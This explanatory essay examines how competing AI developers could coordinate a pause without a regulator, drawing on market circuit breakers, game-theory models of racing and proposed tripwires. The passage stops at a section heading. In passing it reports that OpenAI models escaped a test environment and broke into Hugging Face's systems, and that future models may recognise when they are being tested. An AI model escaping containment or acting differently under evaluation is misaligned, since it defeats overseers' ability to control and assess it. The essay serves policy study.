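# How competing AI developers could pause without a central authority

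## What a pause requires and what is missing without a central authority

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a specified activity, usually the training of more capable models. Campaigners were proposing one as early as 2023. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were saying that they too wanted to go slower, at least if their competitors did the same. But no authority can order all of them to slow down at once, check whether they have obeyed, and punish those who have not. Rivals would have to arrange a pause among themselves, and each could gain by cheating on it.

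The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The American ones mentioned most often are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). To train a model, a developer runs it over huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train a model and to run the finished model for customers. People in the field often measure it in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour. Much the same chips can do both kinds of work, so a data centre that has stopped training may look exactly the same from outside as one that is still training.

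The pace of AI development became a pressing question because AI models began to do AI research. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that in only four years models went from hardly being able to write a line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. The worry is about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a model helps to build a better model, which then helps even more with the next one. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described this loop as already starting across the industry, and as the main reason progress had sped up since the summer. In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he now believes that an extra year or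 two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei wants pacing, which differs from a pause because it slows the improvement of capabilities without stopping development. He says explicitly that training would continue, with more time for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it is. A tripwire is a measurement or event, agreed in advance, that triggers a pause; until it occurs, developers can continue at full speed. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, for example, uses a failed test for dangerous capabilities as the tripwire.

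### How a stock market stops

American stock markets show what a pause looks like when somebody is in charge. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page for investors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, sets out the rules. Trading halts when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 7,000 last night, a drop to 6,510 today would stop trading in shares and futures across American markets for 15 minutes, and a drop to 6,090 would stop it for another 15. At 5,600, the markets would shut until the next day. The two smaller falls don't halt trading from 3:25 p.m. onwards, near the end of the session.

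On the day of a trading halt, no one has to persuade the exchanges to stop. A public number triggers the halt, which binds all of them at the same moment, and trading resumes after a set time. The exchanges also record every trade that passes through them. Like AI developers, they are rivals, and they write much of the rulebook themselves, but they file their rules with a regulator that can approve and enforce them.

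US share prices plunged on 6 May 2010 without triggering the market-wide trading halt. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, gave the US Senate the chronology two weeks later in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9 per cent. It lost another 573 points in the next five minutes and at 2:47 was 9.16 per cent below the previous close, which was not enough to trigger the halt under the rules of the time. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. One stock that had opened above $40 traded at a penny before closing above $40.

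Without a common halt, each market relied on its own rules for slowing trading. When a share's price moved far enough, the New York Stock Exchange switched the share from automatic matching to a slower manual auction, so that a dealer could look for buyers. Other exchanges went on matching orders automatically. Some people in the market thought that orders had simply moved to those exchanges, and that the slowdown had left fewer buyers across the market. Others thought that it had attracted buyers. Schapiro's working hypothesis in May was that the mismatch between exchanges might have made the shortage of buyers worse. The final joint report of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator for futures, did not support this hypothesis.

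The futures market had a cruder safeguard. The main futures contract on the index, the E-mini, traded on a CME Group exchange, whose rules made its computer stop matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. CME Group says the E-mini stopped falling at that moment, while share prices kept falling, and then rallied strongly for the rest of the session. The company credits the pause, but it is not a neutral judge of its own rule, and the recovery may have had another cause.

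The two brakes differed in how much trading they covered. CME's five-second pause stopped all trading in the E-mini, which traded only on CME's exchange. When trading in a share slowed down in New York, it could continue at full speed on other markets. A partial halt therefore seems most likely to work when it covers the whole of an activity, and much less likely to when the activity can move elsewhere. AI development looks more like the shares, because if one developer stops, its customers, investors and researchers can go to a competitor that has not. The exchanges did not want to rely on separate brakes again, and within two weeks of the crash they had filed for a five-minute pause, on all markets at once, in any S&P 500 share that moved more than 10 per cent in five minutes.

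### The jobs that fall to the rivals

Take away the regulator and the common rulebook, and six jobs remain for the rivals to do for themselves.

1. They have to set the trigger. No public index measures how dangerous AI has become, so the developers would need to choose a tripwire and agree on how to measure it, before any of them knows whose model will reach it first.
2. Someone has to declare that the tripwire has gone off. The developer that runs the test is likely to know first and has the most to lose by announcing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, several outside experts believed that the episode might have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI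 had pledged to pause. At the end of that month OpenAI had still not confirmed whether it had.
3. They have to restrict something definite. Most people who want a pause would let developers go on serving customers and working on safety, and would stop only capabilities research, the work that makes models more able. That calls for a line between kinds of work that often share staff, chips and experiments.
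4. They have to verify, which means checking that the others are keeping to the terms. Share trades leave a record at the exchange, whereas training goes on inside private data centres. What counts here is the detection lag, the time between a defection (continuing, openly or in secret, what one has agreed to stop) and the moment when the others can respond to it.
5. They have to punish. Competitors cannot fine one another or take away a licence. Their obvious weapon is to start again themselves, and a conditional commitment, a promise to pause that takes effect only if named others pause too, has that weapon built in. Undoing the gains from cheating is harder. After the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled the most distorted trades in 326 securities, but a developer that has to delete a forbidden model still keeps what it learned by building it.
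6. They have to restart. A market halt ends by the clock. Nobody can say beforehand how long it will take to make a model safe, and a company that resumes a month before its rivals may add a month to its lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability.

The six jobs can be split among several institutions. Stock exchanges write rules that the SEC approves, and a developer could likewise let outsiders do the checking while it kept the decision to restart. But a gap in any one job can undo the rest. Even perfect inspection, for example, is of little use if nobody has said what should stop.

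### Who wanted what in 2026

At the end of July, employees of competing frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatures in one early version and more than 1,200 by the time Nolan reported on it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement says that competitive pressure keeps each company, and each country, from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask anyone to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but the option of one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that the labs should start designing these tools voluntarily,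 before the government gets involved.

Releases of new frontier models slowed in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The comparison fails because a racing official waves the flag, and the AI companies had no one in that role.

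Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Besides recursive self-improvement he gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason, and warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents, similarly misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside examiners with lasting, employee-like access.
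- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed immediately to verification by the evaluators, whatever its rivals did. The limits on the pace of development still depended on other companies and on governments.

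Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the endorsements came within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Altman went further in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, promising that OpenAI will also take in evaluators and saying that it need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before it acts on safety. The other statements only endorsed a direction, which commits the companies to little, and Berkowitz noted that they had yet to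 agree on what "slow" means.

Many people doubt that companies can do this at all. The experts in Nolan's report argue that no single developer can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would take its place, and that the labs therefore want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at the same time. Outside the industry, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), Barack Obama and Kamala Harris demanded public oversight, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause by law. In principle a government could do all six jobs within its own borders, whereas no agreement between companies comes with a court to enforce it. But in September the US government was not offering to do these jobs. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious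 incident. An American law also would not bind China, and Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

President Trump wanted no slowdown. Two days after the essay, he told journalists at his Doonbeg resort that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). The underlying argument is that a developer that pauses gives time to China, an adversary that is not pausing.

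David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, shares that worry. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he responded by telling the two companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He thinks AI should be disciplined by product liability, the duty to pay for harm that one's product causes, rather than by a system of official approvals. If the companies did not slow down by themselves, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal had been a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies already in front. The dare is unfair to a company that sincerely fears being overtaken, since it would behave exactly like an insincere one. But outsiders can observe whether anybody slows down before a law requires it.

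By December, Amodei had published a second essay calling for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic was already running a 14-day version of the limit internally. The Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

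## Why each developer is tempted to continue

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard among people who all seem to want it. Much depends on whether each company, once its rivals had stopped, would stop too or use the chance to get ahead.

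### Two games that are easy to confuse

Take two developers, A and B, each of which must choose between pausing and continuing. Game theorists give the four possible payoffs letters. R, the reward, is what each developer gets if both pause, and P, the punishment, is what each gets if both race. A developer that continues while the other pauses gets T, the temptation, and leaves the other with S, the sucker's payoff. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair:

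| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing; if B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by pausing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term to describe the AI companies' situation in the summer of 2026.

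The table leaves out the danger, which is the reason for pausing in the first place. Suppose that if either developer continues, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both of them with −10 instead of their ordinary payoff. Continuing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
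| A continues | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A does best to pause if B pauses, but still does better to continue if B continues, because the disaster may then strike whether or not A pauses, and continuing at least earns A the profits. Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

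Which game a developer is in depends on its estimate of risk and reward. With these payoffs, it leaves the prisoner's dilemma when it puts the chance of disaster above 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If being the only one to continue is worth 10 rather than 5, that threshold rises to 35 per cent. Two companies with the same evidence can therefore be in different games. If either is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will continue, and the other, expecting this, will continue too.

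The dilemma disappears when the danger is high enough or low enough. If two racers bring a 30 per cent chance of disaster and one brings 20 per cent, A does better to pause even while B races. A developer that thinks the danger negligible may prefer a joint race to a joint pause. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a joint race also scores higher, with two unsafe players getting 2 points each and two safe players getting 1 each. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe average 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe average 68 points multiplied by the chance of surviving the accumulated risk. Playing safe together is therefore better once that risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

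An agreement needs different terms in the two games. In the stag hunt above, A should pause if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to pause, so an inspector who can show that B has stopped is enough, and no threat of punishment is needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by continuing even when it knows B has stopped. Only the prospect of a later loss can persuade A to pause, so the agreement must include a punishment for continuing.

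The executives' public remarks can't show which game they are in. R is higher than P in both, so a chief executive in either could sincerely say that it would be better if everybody stopped. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of such games for testing AI models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. This split is plausible because outside testing is a small burden on a company if its rivals accept it too, whereas a few months of secret training could be very valuable.

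*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent, and varies the severity of a catastrophe relative to the prize, the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty of the technology. If a catastrophe would be severe enough, both states pause voluntarily. If it would be mild relative to the prize, both race, most readily when they are closely matched. There are two kinds of intermediate case. In one, which resembles the stag hunt, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In the other, the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard continues in the hope of overtaking it. The paper argues that a stable pause is becoming more likely,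 because experts, governments and the public increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. This shift in opinion is rather weak evidence of what a government would do with a rival close behind it.

### How patient a developer has to be

Rivals who face a prisoner's dilemma only once have no way out of it, but AI developers face it repeatedly, so a developer tempted to cheat has to consider that the others will resume development once they notice. Under one possible rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, everyone pauses until somebody cheats, and once the cheating is discovered, everyone races forever.

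Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is below 1 because companies are impatient and because the game may end before the next period comes. A developer that keeps to the pause gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A developer that cheats gets T for the m periods before punishment begins and P in every period after that, which adds up to

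T(1 − d^m)/(1 − d) + d^m P/(1 − d).

The pause holds if keeping to it is worth at least as much as cheating. Multiplying both sums by 1 − d and rearranging gives the condition

d^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a payoff received when punishment begins must be worth at least half as much to the developer as the same payoff today. This requires d to be at least 0.5 if punishment begins after one period, and at least about 0.89 if it begins after six.

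Even a large company with long plans may find this condition hard to meet, because d also reflects the chance that there will be no next period. A developer that sees a 10 per cent chance each month that the race will be over has a monthly discount factor of at most 0.9. If it discounts the future for no other reason, it would keep to the pause if detection took six months but break it if detection took seven.

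The condition also assumes that punishment hurts. Rivals punish by racing, which does little harm to a cheat that is already out of reach. Let w be the chance that the cheat gains a decisive lead before punishment starts, and suppose that it then goes on collecting T for ever. The condition becomes

(1 − w) d^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, a pause needs at least these discount factors:

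| Periods before punishment | No chance of a decisive lead | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Above a 50 per cent chance, no amount of patience is enough, even if punishment begins after a single period. A decisive lead in AI might also be worth much more than T. If it pays 10 in every period, even an almost perfectly patient developer will cheat once the chance of getting it passes 22 per cent or so. And that chance probably grows with the detection lag. If each month of secret training adds a 5 per cent chance of a decisive lead, a lag of fourteen months undoes the pause for everybody in the original example. Hence the interest in shortening the lag by inspection. (All this takes for granted that the others eventually identify the cheat correctly; with noisy evidence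 they may punish an innocent company.)

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a richer model in which two firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. When the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not, and the reverse is true when the risk is high. In the middle range both are stable, much as in the stag hunt. In one example from this range, the leading firm faces a rival that always races. Slowing down for a while would leave the leader only about 1.5 per cent worse off than racing, but that is enough to make it race.

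In the next version of the model, each firm can hide its newest capabilities for a fixed time, the lag. A cheat can use the lag to build a permanent lead, because the rival can respond by racing but cannot go faster than full speed. If pacing means half speed, six hidden months of racing produce a permanent lead of three months. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag stays below a certain length, and this limit is very sensitive to the risk. With a constant disaster rate in the formula and the other values from the example, the longest tolerable lag is 0.61 units of time at a rate of 0.9 per unit, but only 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. Developers that come to think the danger is a third smaller would therefore need to catch each other about seven times faster. Even a short lag does not guarantee a pause, because joint racing remains stable in the model however short the lag is.

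Faster detection can even make a pause harder to start. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh treat stopping as irreversible and let each firm learn of the other's stop after a random delay. If firms learn too slowly, both may race until disaster. If they learn faster, each prefers to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped. When each also suspects the other of being a "crazy type" that will never stop, and trust is at a middling level, better detection can at first eliminate the chance of an early stop, because a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

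### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

A much older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows another drawback of openness. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's care, and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful winner gets 1, a disaster gives everyone 0, and a team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

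Armstrong and colleagues calculated the level of care at which no team would gain by changing its own, for three states of knowledge. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

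A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a narrow lead takes risks however capable it is. Reducing hostility between teams makes disaster less likely. With two teams and full knowledge, halving the hostility lowers the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep the trade-off between safety and performance but add luck to a race between two states. They call how strongly a lead in performance improves the odds of winning "decisiveness". At a decisiveness of 1, a state that is half a point ahead wins 62 per cent of the time; at 10, it wins 99 per cent of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities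 become public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety. On balance, making private knowledge public lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. The 2013 finding therefore looks like a special case, though it may be the one that matters if recursive self-improvement turns small leads into large ones.

Not knowing how far along a rival is can be dangerous too. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the US government to delay the bomb for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the Americans put development ahead of safety partly because they were uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

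Both race models describe a single contest, in which no developer can stop, watch the others and respond. They consider the effect of knowing how capable a rival is. In a repeated game, the important knowledge is whether a rival is keeping its word, and cheating is less attractive when others would learn of it sooner. Developers could in principle tell each other whether they are training while keeping their test scores private, but that becomes difficult if a test score triggers the pause.

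### More than two developers

The table for five teams suggests that more teams make disaster more likely. When teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60 per cent. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

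Assurance also gets harder with more developers. In the stag hunt with two, A needed to be 44 per cent sure that B would pause before pausing made sense. Suppose there are five developers, the number of American companies that people mention most often, and that one rival continuing is as bad for A as all four continuing. If A judges each rival separately, it must be about 82 per cent sure that each one will pause. With ten developers, it must be 91 per cent sure of each.

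Punishment also becomes less targeted. If one of five companies cheats and the other four resume development in response, the four also punish one another. When the cheater is a small company far behind the frontier, the others may prefer to tolerate the cheating, and the small company can predict this.

Some of these difficulties would disappear if every developer could see immediately when another stopped. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that under this condition two rational firms will not push the technology past a certain point, and it extends the argument to any number of firms. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it stop, that any firm that stops later will also be seen, and that the last firm left would rather stop than race alone. But every step of the argument relies on immediate news and on everyone's confidence that the others are rational, and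 real companies have neither.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

Without an agreement, a developer that wants to be careful can use its lead to slow down. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival that moves at the same speed. If it stops completely, the rival catches up in six months. If it drops to half speed, the rival needs a year. A developer with a lead of only a few weeks can slow down very little on its own without falling behind.

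Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries, so he ties the democracies' slowdown to the size of their lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls even while it seeks an agreement with China. He also admits a tension in Anthropic's own position. A leading company has more power to pull others towards safe practices, but by being ahead it speeds up the whole field.

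The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this objection in its title, and Anthropic's own warnings give it some support. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If they can close the gap while American companies work at full speed, they should close it sooner when those companies slow down.

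But a rival that copies the leader has less to copy if the leader slows down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American work would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, suppose that half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that this half slows in proportion to the leader's progress. When the leader drops to half speed, the rival drops to three-quarters speed, and the lead lasts two years instead of one. If all of the rival's progress came from copying, it would never catch up.

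Nobody knows how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American models. *America First*, an August 2026 essay that explores the same idea, concedes that it is speculation and notes that Chinese researchers pioneered several techniques now central to American models. A pause by the leader also wouldn't slow a rival immediately. A rival six months behind could keep copying what the leader had already released, and would run short of material only as it drew level. Distillation relies mainly on public models, so American companies could deprive rivals of material by withholding releases while they kept racing internally. This would protect their lead without making recursive self-improvement any safer.

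Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead over China is better measured in compute than in months. The United States is a few months ahead in research, but it has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American developer has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which in Parrack's estimate makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could match its counterpart's entire compute with less than 30 per cent of its own and use the rest for safety, security and customers. A steadier pace might not lose much time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. It would also give developers time to protect their models from theft, which can erase a lead overnight.

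This is a good argument for slowing down but a weaker one for stopping, because a company that has stopped gets no benefit from being able to move faster. It also depends on keeping Chinese developers from getting the chips. Anthropic says, according to The Decoder, that Chinese developers have much less hardware but stay close to the frontier by copying and by using smuggled chips and American compute in foreign data centres.

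Letting a rival catch up may itself be dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that gave up its whole lead to be cautious could therefore cause the laggard to stop holding back.

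How much this matters depends on what a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never shows how a marginal advantage in frontier models turns into military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a small lead is worth less than both governments suppose, T is lower and a decisive lead less likely, and the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than they think. A lead may also hinder an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An American government anxious to preserve its lead would want to offer roughly that kind of deal.

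## What sets off a pause and how rivals agree that it has been set off

Developers that all want to pause still have to agree on when. The triggers proposed so far are a failed safety test, a number measured during training, or an accident. The trigger has to come early enough for the pause to matter, and a company must not be able to avoid it by making its model look weaker than it is.

### A failed test

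Alaga and Schuett wrote their scheme for coordinated pausing in 2023, when developers had only begun to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause if it detected a sufficiently dangerous capability. That alone would leave its rivals free to carry on, so the scheme extends the pause to them, in five steps:

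1. Developers or outside auditors test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

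The paper describes four versions, which differ mainly in who does the work:

| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals find out | Who checks compliance | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Published results | Only whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers | The developers together |
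| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An auditor | The regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results without promising to pause, and researchers and the public press them to stop if the results look bad. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions, partly because a developer that runs its own tests can, on purpose or not, run them so that its model stays below the threshold.

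Of these arrangements, only the legal duty needs a government. A pausing agreement is a contract with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator. According to the paper, developers probably wouldn't sign one, and a company that did could still pay the penalty and keep training. It is also unclear whether competition law allows such a contract. With a mutual auditor, every developer hires the same outside examiner and authorises it in advance to warn the others, which makes it much harder for a company to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

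None of the versions defines failure. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model gets through. They leave the level to later research and don't settle which models count as similar. If an OpenAI model failed a hacking test, Google, which would gain by avoiding a pause, would have to decide whether one of its own models, with a different design and training data, was similar enough to require one.

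Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argues that stopping models that look too capable or too risky is a fundamentally bad way to pace AI. He objects that companies keep finding better training methods while the models are on hold, and that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He was commenting on a different proposal, but both objections apply to coordinated pausing. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to stop publishing related research, but were less certain that developers should stop conducting it.

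### Policies that cover only a company's own models

Many developers have already stated conditions under which they would pause. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies requiring certain safeguards if a model becomes dangerous in some stated way, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta, for instance, promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

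Each policy covers only the company's own models. If a Meta model crosses Meta's threshold, Meta stops, but Google does not have to stop until a Google model crosses Google's threshold. The first company to reach a dangerous capability therefore stops alone while the others catch up, and its staff know this when they interpret their test results. Coordinated pausing removes this disadvantage because all the companies stop when any one company's model fails a test.

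The companies also set their thresholds at different levels. For biological weapons, METR quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold as meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's highest listed level was substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a policy and comply with it, but lets each define its own thresholds. Adding the words "or if a rival's model does" to existing policies would therefore not be enough to create a joint tripwire.

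### A shared limit on prediction error

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a single number for everyone on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

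log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score ln 2, or about 0.69. The table shows OpenAI's figures, from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

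| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that nobody may be testing for it yet. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which would make a failed test a less reliable trigger for a pause. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI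 behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He does not say where the first limit should be.

Compute would be easier for outsiders to estimate, but it has become a poor guide to capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A compute threshold based on those outside estimates would have been too high.

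Developers may not have long to settle on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

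#### Comparing companies

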